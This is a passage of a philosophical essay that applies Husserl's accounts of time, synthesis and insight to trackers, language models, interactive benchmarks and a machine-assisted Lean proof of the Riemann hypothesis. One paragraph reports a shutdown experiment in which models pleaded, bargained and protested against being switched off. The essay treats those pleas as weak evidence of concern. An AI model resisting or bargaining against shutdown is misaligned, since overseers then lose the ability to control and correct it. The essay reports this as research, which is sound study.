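A model can go through a series of states without representing a series of events, just as a pendulum's swings follow one another without being about anything. Van Gelder's network was in danger of doing only this. Grush's tracker is more like a printed timetable, which represents a series of departures although nothing in it moves. At step 2, the tracker's estimate assigns positions to steps 1, 2 and 3 all at once.

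A timetable is about departures only because people read it that way, and Searle would say the same of the tracker. But suppose the tracker has to use its estimates to learn the bead's speed and guide a mechanical hand to catch the bead. A speed is a difference between positions, so the tracker has to treat 11 as the earlier position and 19 as the later one. If it mixed them up, it would send the hand in the wrong direction. It also treats the positions differently because a new reading can only correct its estimate for step 1, while the hand can still prepare for step 3. This gives Mensch a better account of the mark $R$ in his process than a time stamp could, because the machine itself uses the estimate as an estimate of something earlier.

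However, the hand could catch the bead without the bead's movement appearing to anything. The calculation also doesn't require a particular pace. An engineer could stop the program overnight between steps 2 and 3, and in the morning the same numbers would lead to the same catch. A program could even receive both readings together, as the Apperception Engine does, and work out 11 and 19 in a single calculation. Its result would represent the same succession, but it would never have estimated 12 or predicted 22, so no reading would have differed from a prediction. If experience of time requires a present that moves on, we have to judge a model by how it reaches its estimates as well as by the estimates themselves.

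Prentner notes a related difficulty, that when a modeller reads one state as following another, "earlier" and "later" may belong only to an outside observer's ordering and not to the system's own perspective. Husserl's distinction between three levels of time strengthens this objection. Bogotá and Djebbara describe the levels as objects in clock time, objects as they last in experience, and the flow of consciousness itself, with each level making the previous one possible. Models of retention describe the experienced objects and connect them with clock time, but if Husserl was right, no process in clock time can explain the flow. Someone who rejects this part of Husserl's philosophy can ignore the objection, but then cannot cite him in support of the claim that a process in clock time is enough.

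### What the modellers claim

Ramstead, Seth and colleagues (2022), in *From Generative Models to Generative Passages*, gave this field its current programme, which they call *computational phenomenology*. They start from a phenomenologist's description of a kind of experience and look for the process of inference that would best explain it. They use the methods of natural science but remain agnostic about whether everything in experience is physical and whether all knowledge rests on causal explanation. They acknowledge that Husserl would probably have opposed the project, because he thought that the sciences depend on standards of truth and evidence that they cannot supply themselves, and that things must appear to someone before a science can study them.

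Bogotá and Djebbara say they do not want to reduce phenomenology to mathematics. They think the variables in a model of consciousness have meaning only by reference to structures that someone has already described from experience. They suggest using their model to study people whose sense of time is disturbed. One patient with schizophrenia reported that while watching television, "Every scene jumps to the next, there is no connection." A modeller could try to find out which change to the links between past, present and future would produce such a report. Success would be good evidence that the model describes something about how human beings experience time, but not that the computer experiences anything.

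All of this work starts with an experience that somebody is known to have and proposes a process that might explain it, whereas Mensch needs to infer an experience from a process. Pae comes closest to doing so by proposing a signature that researchers could look for in machines, but a magnet can show the same signature.

The most direct way to defend Mensch is to deny that anything is missing. Prentner writes that the question about a computer is how far it exhibits certain relational structures, not whether it has a "magic sauce" that nobody can define. Dennett defended a more radical version of this view for decades. Biologists once thought that living things needed a vital force in addition to their chemistry. They gave up the idea once they had explained growth, reproduction and metabolism, because the force had nothing left to explain. Similarly, once we have explained how a system keeps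 track of earlier notes, anticipates later ones and is startled by an F sharp, perhaps "experiencing the melody" will add nothing to the explanation.

The comparison with life is a good reason not to assume that something extra must exist, but a less convincing reason to think that nothing extra does. Growth and reproduction are things that organisms do, and an explanation of how they do them is complete. Husserl started from the melody *appearing* to someone, and it isn't obvious that this is one more thing the listener does. Prentner doesn't hold very firmly to the remark about magic sauce, allowing in the same paper that machines could behave in sophisticated ways without consciousness and granting that the paper's structural markers "do not operationalize consciousness itself".

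Defenders of the reply must also say which structure is sufficient. If revising the past and anticipating the future is enough, the bead tracker and old speech-recognition software already experience time. Some philosophers would accept that they do, to a very small degree. Those who would not must add a requirement, perhaps a body with needs, as Dreyfus thought, or a single life in which habits grow out of one another, as 楊 thinks. Either requirement would mean that retention and protention, as these models reproduce them, are only part of what it takes to hear a tune.

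## Language models and the claim that they synthesize a world

Engineers developed language models to predict text, whereas the bead tracker and the active-inference models came from attempts to explain how we experience time. Yet a language model also interprets each new item through the ones before it and assigns probabilities to what may come next. Some philosophers therefore say that it performs a synthesis, though they disagree about whether the result is a world.

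### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all language models use an architecture called the *transformer*. The model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a long list of numbers, called a *vector*. At first the vector for "it" is the same whether the sentence is about dice or taxes. The model then revises the vectors in a series of layers, so that each vector comes to depend on its token's context.

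The main operation in a layer is *attention*. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, describe how it compares the query of one token with the keys of others to determine how much each of their values should contribute. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. What token $i$ takes from its context is

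$$c_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query.

Suppose the text so far is "The die rolled off the table because it", and comparing the query for "it" with the earlier keys gives scores of 2 for "die", 1 for "table", 0 for "rolled", and far below 0 for the rest. The formula turns these scores into proportions of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so "it" takes most of its new content from "die". The model makes many such comparisons in parallel and repeats the process in every layer. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for each token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more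 probable.

This resembles Husserl's synthesis in that the model combines many items under rules, and earlier items affect both how it represents the present one and what it predicts next. The model can also reinterpret earlier items in a limited way. In "She sat on the bank, which was steep and muddy", it computes the vectors for "bank" before it reaches "steep" and never revises them. But the vectors for "steep" can combine information from both words and encode that the bank is a riverbank. Similarly, the bead tracker produced a new estimate of an earlier position.

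The comparison with protention is weaker. While a model is writing, software picks each token from the model's probabilities and feeds it back as input, so nothing outside the model can contradict the prediction. An improbable token in a user's message will affect what the model writes afterwards, but bad predictions change the model's weights only during training. For Husserl's viewer, the surprise at the hollow die and the correction of later expectations belong to one continuous experience.

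### Traces of other people's experience

Most of a language model's training data also come from human perception. Someone once turned a die over, noticed that opposite faces add up to seven, and wrote it down. A model trained on that sentence receives a fact already divided into objects and properties. In Husserl's terms, people have already done the passive synthesis that supplied those objects.

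The model also cannot change what it receives during this training by moving. A training text may describe the die from the left, but the model cannot walk around the die to compare. Adding photographs does not change this, because the photographer chose where to stand.

Mensch has written about one such model, Google's LaMDA. In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared it sentient after conversations in which it produced statements that it was aware of its existence and felt happiness and sadness. Mensch acknowledges LaMDA's ability with language but, drawing on Emmanuel Levinas's phenomenology of embodiment, denies that it is sentient, because it has no body and no lived experience. In his 1991 article he required a process with the right order in time and did not give the body this importance. The two positions are consistent if a machine can be directed at things without being sentient,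 but then the intentionality he allowed machines in 1991 would amount to much less than human perception.

### Fazi's world within

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi calls the output of language models "synthetic" in the older sense of "put together", rather than the common sense of "artificial". In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), Fazi argues that a language model produces real language because it unifies many representations into a whole, as Kant thought a mind must do with its sensations.

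Fazi accepts that nothing connects the model's words to things. A model can link the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it has no childhood summers by the Mediterranean to link them to. Harnad used a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to argue that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning. Fazi instead concludes that the relations among the model's vectors make up a reality of their own. Replying to a critic in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi calls this reality "a representational world within" and distinguishes it from the world that people share.

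Fazi replaces the unity of Kant's "I think" with the unity of a structure. The idea comes from structuralism, a twentieth-century movement that explained a sign's meaning by its differences from the other signs in a system. Such a structure can refer to itself without anyone reflecting. Fazi does not claim that models copy human thinking, and reserves judgement on whether they understand. Fazi doubts that the mind in general is a computer, but takes seriously the possibility that computation is one kind of mind.

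On this view, a made-up book title is an error only for the people who read it. The model has continued the text in the most probable way, as it does when the title is real. Fazi is right that the mechanism is the same, but that doesn't mean the model's own structure contains no errors. Ackermann and Emanuilov consider a prompt that asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. A model may write a fluent essay on the subject and still, when asked directly, give the correct dates for both men, who lived nearly two thousand years apart. The essay then conflicts with the model's other output as well as with history, so it fails even if the standard is coherence within the model's world.

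Another difficulty is that even an encyclopedia with thorough cross-references has structural unity. Fazi can answer that a model builds new structures rather than merely containing one. But the Apperception Engine also builds new structures, and its unity did not settle whether anything appeared to it.

### Denson's case for a single world

Shane Denson, a philosopher of media, criticizes Fazi in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. He agrees that language models perform a synthesis but denies that they have worlds of their own. His title adapts that of a 1974 paper in which the American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people with very different languages or theories live in different worlds.

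1. If people organise experience through a conceptual scheme, the scheme shows in their language. Languages that we can translate into each other share a scheme.
2. A completely different scheme would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
3. We recognise sounds or marks as a language only by managing to interpret a good part of them.
4. So we could never have grounds for saying both that something is a language and that its scheme is completely different from ours.

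Local failures of translation still make sense, but only against a background of agreement. Denson applies this to the invented book title. Readers can identify it as false only because they take most of the surrounding text to be about real books and authors. If the output is language, as Fazi insists, it is about the world its readers live in.

Fazi replies that people and models share tokens but not what the tokens stand for. If aliens landed, we might learn to talk with them, but they would still have come from a world of their own. Fazi therefore distinguishes three worlds: the machine's, the human one, and a third that people and machines might come to share.

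Davidson's argument does not fit this case as well as Denson needs it to. According to Davidson, an interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true and assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs agree with the interpreter's own. Denson concedes that we do not ascribe beliefs to a language model. The beliefs that connect its output with the world are those of the millions of people who wrote the training text, and these people serve, in Denson's phrase, as the model's "exteriorized senses". This is a good explanation of how the text can be about the world, but it leaves open whether the model has a world in the sense that matters to Husserl. A guidebook to Rome is about Rome because of what its author saw there, but the guidebook does not experience the city. Denson ends cautiously, suggesting that Heidegger's description of animals as "poor in world" may be just right for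 machines.

Denson recommends Jean-Paul Sartre's early work in place of Kant's unity. Sartre argued that consciousness contains no self until someone reflects. A person running for a bus is aware of the bus and the closing doors, and thinks "I am running" only later, if at all. In Husserl's descriptions of the tree and the melody, the views and notes also come together before any reflection. Denson thinks this suits language models, in which no self seems to do the combining.

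Sartre, however, removed only the self from consciousness, so the sprinter's awareness of the bus is still an experience. To find the same synthesis in a machine, one would already have to know that the machine experiences something. Fazi similarly objects that Husserl's notion of things becoming present describes an encounter in lived experience, and so makes the machine seem *more* human than talk of representations does.

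### Relations without concern

Ackermann and Emanuilov compare attention in a transformer with the web of purposes that Heidegger called a world. A transformer gives each token its significance through its relations to other tokens, and these relations reflect those in human life because people wrote the text it was trained on. But for Heidegger, time, mood and care hold the web together. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the model's tokens refer only to other tokens and that the resulting space is "flat". They expect a model to produce fluent nonsense wherever a sensible answer depends on having lived in a world.

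Ackermann and Emanuilov's seven examples come from GPT-4. In one, the flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf in the prompt, but the flashlight was on the shelf in the answer. In another, a man who had forgotten his umbrella reached for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain. Current models rarely make such mistakes. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this progress and attribute it to "scaffolding", which they take to include search tools and further training by trial and reward. The label fits a search tool, which is separate from the model, but further training changes the same weights that attention uses. If every improvement counts as scaffolding, no success could count against their theory. They also hold that a model can't abstain because it must always produce another token, but a model can abstain by producing the tokens for "I don't know".

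Their experiment on shutdown bears more directly on whether anything matters to a model. They gave each of twelve models three versions of a message about being shut down, ten times per version: a plain one, one preceded by a fictional history of reasoning, and one preceded by a reminder that the model had no self or goals. The fictional history led to more pleading, bargaining and protest in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder reduced such language in most. These signs of concern depended heavily on a few lines of text, whereas a rabbit's thirst doesn't depend on what anyone tells it. So a model's plea to stay switched on is poor evidence that it cares. But the experiment can't show that nothing matters to the model, because what people say about their own wishes also depends on how someone asks.

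### Deep learning as habit

Fazi and many engineers describe a neural network as building representations inside itself. In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) want to use Merleau-Ponty to describe deep learning without such representations. A blind man new to a cane may feel pressure in his palm and work out that there is a kerb. Once he is used to the cane, he feels the kerb at its tip. On Merleau-Ponty's view, his past experience has settled like sediment into a habit, which shapes what he perceives without his consulting a stored picture of a kerb.

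Beckmann and colleagues see the same pattern in training. The examples adjust the weights, and all the weights then help process each new input. The researchers compare a network that learned to detect how far a photograph had been rotated with people who looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright to these people. Merleau-Ponty thought that the objects in the room, above all faces, anchor such a change, and the network also relied heavily on faces. The comparison is suggestive, but faces are useful clues for any system that has to work out which way is up, so two very different processes could both come to rely on them.

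Beckmann and colleagues' account of concepts is more useful for language models. A concept enables people to recognise things and to draw inferences about them, but a person can have one ability without the other. Someone who has never seen a platypus, even in a picture, may still know that it is a mammal. Beckmann and colleagues connect language modelling with the ability to draw inferences. On this account, a model trained only on text would know about everything, including dice, the way this person knows about platypuses. It could infer a great deal about things without being able to recognise any of them by sight.

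Beckmann and colleagues disagree with Fazi less than the titles of their papers suggest. Beckmann and colleagues object to inner symbols that each stand for one thing in the outside world. Fazi also denies that a model's representations match human concepts one to one, and describes them as patterns spread across the network. They still disagree about whether such a pattern represents anything for the model or only for the researcher who examines it.

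Beckmann and colleagues admit that their comparison has a gap. Perceivers constantly adjust what they see as time passes, while a network carries out its operations one after another without, in their view, any lived time. Two experimental studies from 2025 examine this gap in different ways.

### A map of the years

In Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, the question was how models arrange the years of the calendar. They asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a million ratings per model. As a control, they presented the same figures as plain numbers. They then tested which measure of distance best predicted the ratings. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of a reference year $R$, one candidate was

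$$d(i,j)=\big|\log|R-i|-\log|R-j|\big|.$$

With $R=2025$, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is about 0.69, roughly 34 times the distance between 1525 and 1535 (about 0.02), though both pairs are ten years apart. People's judgements of quantities such as brightness and weight show a similar compression, known as the Weber–Fechner law.

This measure gave the best fit for most of the models, and larger models showed the pattern more clearly. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the units examined in the networks responded more to a figure labelled as a year than to the same figure labelled as a number. In the larger models, these units were least active for years near the present. In the later layers, simple statistical readouts could recover the distances from the reference year.

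These results count against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that nothing in a transformer's space of meanings encodes chronology, at least for the larger models. They do not show that the models have a sense of the present as Husserl meant it. Li and colleagues set the reference year at 2025 themselves. When they estimated it from the ratings instead, the clearest cases ranged from 2010 for one Llama model to 2024 for GPT-4o. A listener's now moves on with every note, but a model's reference year stays where training left it, even when someone consults the model two years later.

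The map may largely reflect what people write about. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven arrangement in three models that only turn text into vectors, and they conclude that the training text supplies much of the structure. People have written far more about the differences between 2005 and 2015 than about those between 1525 and 1535, and almost nothing that would distinguish 2410 from 2420. Husserl would class a judgement about such dates with knowledge of history rather than with retention, which concerns what has only just passed, such as a note that has just stopped.

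### Telling how long something takes

A listener also hears how long a note lasts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested whether a language model registers the passage of time while it works. They proposed that a model can use tokens as a rough clock, because writing more tokens takes longer.

Their first experiment asked six models to judge which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to produce, using 300 pairs of replies with very different lengths. Some versions of the prompt included the number of tokens, and others included timestamps. The hardest version included both, but the timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, so the right answer was the shorter reply.

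| Models (two of each kind) | No extra cue | Token counts | Timestamps that fit the lengths | Token counts and conflicting timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 67–80% | 93–99% | 77–81% | 13–16% |
| Large | 84–91% | 99.9% | 94–97% | 40–49% |
| Trained to reason | 88–92% | 100% | 99% | 94–99% |

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the models 2,017 questions, with and without a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The plea shortened answers by about 11% on common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 5.5% on difficult science questions, and accuracy hardly fell on any of the three. In the third experiment, four models had to find a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds. Two of the models wrote less and less as time ran out, one was brief throughout, and one cut its reasoning sharply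 after the first move.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, but their experiments support only the more modest claim that models can reason about durations and act on the result. A reader can infer that a longer text took longer to write without perceiving that time pass, and in the version without extra cues, the prompt even stated that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. In the bomb game, the prompt before each move included the number of seconds left, so the models did not need to perceive time passing. The shorter answers to hurried users may only reflect the association between "quickly" and "briefly" in ordinary language, a possibility that Wang and colleagues also discuss.

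Their description of how a chatbot works shows a larger difference between it and Husserl's listener. The model computes nothing between a user's messages. It receives the messages in order but not the time between them, so a reply after a few minutes looks the same as one after a month unless it contains a date. Husserl's listener would hear a long silence after the melody's third note, and the silence would soon disappoint the expectation of a fourth. Georg Northoff and Steven Gouveia, writing in the same journal issue as Mensch on LaMDA, argue that people have a point of view because the rhythms of brain, body and surroundings are aligned, and that ChatGPT has nothing comparable. They leave open whether a future machine could have it.

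### Unfamiliar games

The models discussed so far have only received text, but models can also act and observe the results, which brings back some of the if-then conditions in the rule for the die. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the goal is and how the game responds, and then plan. Human testers could solve every game, but in the spring of 2026 the best models could solve almost none. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

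By November, models had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Scores can also depend on the test setup, in a way that bears on retention. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it has saved. Another setup also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in the first setup and 99.9% in the second. How much of its past a system carries into each move therefore greatly affects how well it handles something new. The preserved state is still stored data, though, so someone who doubted that a drawer of slips could amount to retention has the same reason to doubt that this does.

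GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine traces of human experience, because nobody had written about these games. The model may have learned from people's writing how to investigate a puzzle, but it had to find the rules by acting and correcting its predictions.

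The model's method is closer to the Apperception Engine's than to the way Husserl's viewer perceives. It formulates rules in symbols and reasons about them, which Husserl would call active synthesis. A person playing the same game usually sees at once that a group of coloured squares is one thing that moves, and only then asks what makes it move.

### Misreading a picture

Photographs and drawings require a different ability, the kind of seeing people do without working anything out. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests models on this intuitive visual reasoning and sorts their mistakes by type. In one comparison, models attempted 387 visual tasks both directly and in an agent loop, where they could work in several steps. In the loop, mistakes about which way something was facing fell from 117 to 93, and mistakes about size, distance or fit fell from 137 to 105. But mistakes where a model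 took things that overlapped in the picture to be lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

Husserl's theory suggests a reason. When a cup overlaps a lamp in a photograph, the two may be touching or metres apart. Someone in the room could tell which by leaning sideways, because things at different distances shift by different amounts. Someone looking at the photograph can't do this, but they have leaned sideways many times before, and on Husserl's view those movements have left habits that now shape what they see. A model trained on text and still images has no such history.

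This explanation fits the results, but so do others. A model may receive the image at too low a resolution, or may have learned from captions that seldom mention depth. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could test whether training on movement removes these errors when other kinds of additional training do not.

### Learning from video and from action

Video supplies some of what text and photographs lack. A model that learns to predict the next frames of a video has to account for things that turn, pass behind one another and come back into view. If it predicts a five on the far side of a die and the video shows a two, its prediction fails in much the same way as a viewer's would.

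But the person holding the camera made the movements. Husserl's viewer can feel whether he is moving, so he can tell a turning die from a resting one that he is walking around. A video model has to infer the difference from the picture, for instance from whether the background also moves. It often can, but if the die fills the frame against a black cloth, films of the two cases may be identical, and watching them for longer would not help to distinguish them.

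A robot controller does not have this problem if it trains on its own camera images together with a record of its movements. The household robots from Physical Intelligence are trained this way, and their network also learned from text and pictures on the web. Such a machine combines other people's descriptions of things with data from handling them itself. It could take from its training text the claim that a five lies opposite the two, then pick up the die, turn it over and check.

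## The calculating machine and the difference between having a world and understanding one

A robot that turns a die over to check a claim about its far side has evidence beyond the words of the claim. Husserl thought that all reasoning about things must be able to go back to experience in this way. He illustrated reasoning without grounds with a much simpler machine, which does sums correctly but has no insight into why they are correct.

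### Signs that stand in for thoughts

Husserl had trained as a mathematician. In *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891) and an essay on signs from the same period, he considered how people calculate with numbers they can't picture. As 楊 explains, he distinguished between having a thing itself in view and having only a sign that refers to it. A name can refer to a friend in another country, and the numeral 27 refers to more things than anyone can take in at a glance. In calculation, signs can also take the place of thoughts. Husserl called such signs *surrogates*. People work with them without considering what they refer to or why each step is allowed.

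To add 27 and 15, a child can follow the rule taught at school. Seven and five make twelve, so the child writes the 2 and carries the 1. Two, one and the carried 1 make four, so the child writes 4 to the left of the 2 and gets 42. A child can do this perfectly without knowing that the carried 1 stands for ten.

Here is the same sum, worked with attention to what the numerals mean:

$$27+15=(20+7)+(10+5)=(20+10)+12=(20+10+10)+2=42.$$

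The carried 1 stands for a ten. Suppose we are adding two piles of matches, each tied in bundles of ten with the rest loose. The seven and five loose matches make twelve, and ten of these make another bundle. Tying them together regroups the matches without changing how many there are. Someone who sees this knows why the rule gives the right answer for any two numbers.

The difference shows when the rule no longer fits. To add 25 minutes of trailers to a film of 1 hour 47 minutes, a child who knows only the rule for carrying may write 1.47 + 0.25 = 1.72, while one who knows why people carry will carry at sixty and get 2 hours 12 minutes.

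Husserl saw nothing wrong with calculating by rule. Lopes quotes his remark that mathematics consists of "towering thought-piles", which human minds are too limited to build if they have to keep the meaning of every sign in view. But Husserl thought that people who use signs as surrogates can at any moment go back from a sign to what it stands for, even if they aren't doing so while they calculate.

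### Causes and grounds

In the *Logical Investigations* (1900), Husserl used a calculating machine to attack *psychologism*, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. He argued that even when a machine calculates correctly, its results are produced by physical laws, not arithmetical ones. The physical process must still be connected to the arithmetic, and Lopes uses a marble-counting machine to show that a machine's mechanics must suit the sum it performs. In one version, the machine has a row of toggles, each at 0 or 1. A marble flips the toggle on the right. If that toggle was at 1, it goes to 0 and the marble rolls on to flip the next one. Suppose the toggles are at 101, which is five in binary. One marble changes them to 110, which is six, and a second changes them to 111, which is seven, so the machine has added two to five. Gravity and the shape of the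 toggles explain every movement, and the answer is right because the toggles change in the same order as the binary numerals.

Now suppose that the toggle on the right is worn and sticks, so the machine still shows 110 after the second marble. The sum is wrong, even though everything in the machine happened according to the laws of physics. A physicist can explain why 110 appeared but needs arithmetic to say that it is a mistake. For Husserl, the cause of a result explains why it occurs, while its ground is what makes it true. The results of his calculating machine have causes, but the machine doesn't know their grounds. He wrote that it "understands neither itself nor the meaning of its performances".

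Husserl allows that something driven by causes might still have insight. In the same passage he imagines that a person's thinking runs like the machine, while a second act of thinking recognises the results as correct. He adds that this second act could itself be the work of the same thinking machine or another one. So the calculating machine falls short because nothing in it recognises that the result is right, not because it has a mechanism. Husserl leaves open here whether some other machine could recognise this.

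The philosopher Elmar Holenstein used Husserl's surrogates in 1988 to argue that computers can think. According to 楊, Holenstein reasoned that if people do part of their thinking without attending to what their signs mean, a machine can do that part the same way. He compared the computer with a book, which can contain a program's instructions but does not carry them out. A computer carries them out and can even develop its own categories, so Holenstein credited it with a kind of knowledge. He called this knowledge *functional* and human knowledge *cognitive*.

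The book shows that storing a rule differs from following it. But the marble machine also follows its rule, so it would have functional knowledge if following a rule were enough. Holenstein's terms also distinguish machines from people without explaining the difference. He did find part of the explanation in passive synthesis, which keeps what a person has learned available as habit.

Mensch's distinction between calculating and giving reasons for the calculation is easier to apply, because we can ask for the reasons. But a language model that gets 42 can also write out the explanation with the matches, and can carry at sixty when adding minutes. If giving reasons only means producing them on request, some machines can now do it. Anyone who still denies that these machines understand sums has to hold that understanding requires more than producing the right words.

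Dretske held, and McIntyre agrees, that someone counts as adding 27 and 15 only if they write 42 partly because of what the numerals mean to them. The toggles mean nothing to the marble machine. They flip because a marble hits them, and they would flip the same way if people used the machine to choose which of eight songs to play next. Dretske concluded that a system whose symbols mean nothing to it only simulates adding, however reliable its results.

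Most people would still say that a pocket calculator adds, but they may mean only that it is useful for doing sums, which Dretske could accept. His requirement is harder to apply to systems that learn. Even in people, neurons fire because other neurons make them fire, so meaning does not act on them directly, but it may explain how they came to be arranged as they are. Suppose a robot's training strengthened an internal state because that state occurred when two dice were in view. What the state indicates would then help explain what the robot does now. This gives a trained network a better claim to be adding than the marble machine has, though someone could still ask whether the state means "two" to the robot or only to the people who study it.

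### Why thinking is not yet having thoughts

楊 requires much more than this. On 楊's reading of Husserl, machines can think but do not have thoughts, for the following reasons.

1. People can think with signs alone, but such thinking is genuine only if the thinker can return to an experience that would fulfil it.
2. For claims about things in the world, this experience is perception. "The sky is salty" is a grammatical sentence, but people who have seen the sky know that it can have a colour and not a taste.
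3. Perceptions do not come singly. *Motives* connect them with feelings, movements and habits. Someone who sees their bus coming waves, because they expect the driver to stop for a wave and perhaps to drive past otherwise.
4. Motives of this kind exist only for a being that lives through them from within. It has a body with which it can act, and its experience keeps shaping its habits and character for as long as it lives.
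5. A machine's program relates inputs to outputs. Even if engineers copied every habit that a person has, the program would model the person's motives from outside and would not have them.

The second step concerns only knowledge of the world. 楊 notes that mathematical knowledge has its own kind of intuition and sets it aside, so the argument does not directly apply to Husserl's calculating machine. Husserl held that 5 + 2 = 7 is true whoever judges it, but he still wanted to describe the experience in which it becomes evident to someone. 楊's argument leaves open whether that experience must involve a body.

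The third step uses "reason" very broadly. In 楊's example, a smoker's craving is a reason for reaching for a cigarette because it makes the movement intelligible, though it doesn't justify smoking. Husserl distinguished rational motivation from motivation by association. The calculating machine lacked grounds in the narrow sense, since it could not show that its answer was right. A dog that waits at the door every evening cannot show that anything is right either, but it has many motives. So the first step is about understanding a world, while the third and fourth are about having one. 楊 joins them by holding that grounds for claims about things must lead back to perceptions, and that motives connect those perceptions. Someone could accept this and still deny that a being needs grounds to have thoughts about a bus.

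To support the contrast between people and machines, 楊 cites image-recognition programs that misread a stop sign as a 45 speed limit after someone stuck a few blocks on it. Such errors show that those programs' sign recognition was fragile, but a program that made none would still fail at the fifth step. The argument therefore rests on the claim that machines have nothing "from within", and better performance would not refute it.

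For 楊, anything that has thoughts is alive, though its life need not have a biological origin. This makes it difficult to use a machine's lifelessness as evidence against it, because we would have to find out whether the machine has thoughts before we could call it lifeless.

Appearances do not help much either. Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face and a stock of witty replies, became well known in 2017. 楊 recalls that a presenter who sang a love song with it said he felt as if he had fallen in love. Husserl had described something similar in people who know they are looking at a mannequin and still can't help seeing a person. People can know that Sophia's designers scripted its conversation and still feel that somebody is talking to them. A machine's fluent explanation of why we carry the 1 could easily have the same effect.

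### Proofs that nobody fully understands

Mathematical proofs are a good test for the criterion of giving reasons, because a proof is a series of reasons. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, states where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers on it.

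Lean's checker works by formal rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes its core as a small piece of code that uses basic axioms to make sure that an argument has no gaps. We can see what this involves with a sum. Let $S(n)$ be the number after $n$, and define addition by two rules, $a+0=a$ and $a+S(b)=S(a+b)$. Then

$$5+2=5+S(1)=S(5+1)=S(5+S(0))=S(S(5+0))=S(S(5))=S(6)=7.$$

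Each step has a ground, either one of the two rules or the definition of a numeral. The marble machine also gets from five to seven, but its toggles don't record any grounds. A system that produces a proof in Lean does supply grounds, in the sense of premises from which the result follows. Husserl's complaint about the calculating machine would therefore need some change to apply to such a system.

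Fulfilment, in Husserl's sense, also requires insight into the rules themselves. Someone might ask why $a+S(b)$ should equal $S(a+b)$. With two piles of matches in front of them, they can see that adding one match to the second pile adds one to the total, however many there were before. They then see what the rule is about. A longer derivation could not replace this experience, because it would start from other rules, and the person could ask the same question about those. Lean's checker applies the rules correctly without any such experience.

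People are for now in a similar position with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who thinks that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true and have complete grounds for it, but they don't yet see why it is true, much as the child who gets 42 doesn't see why the rule works.

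This may change. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he had condensed its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A system can therefore supply the grounds for a result, and a person can gain insight into them later.

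It is harder to say whether Claude had insight of its own. Lean's checker only tests the steps it is given, whereas Claude had to find steps worth proposing, and Alpöge said Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, in an earlier attempt, did not settle the hypothesis but found a new related result. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper, which would give reasons in the ordinary sense, for readers who want to follow the argument and not only verify it. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the work to understand how it related to earlier research.

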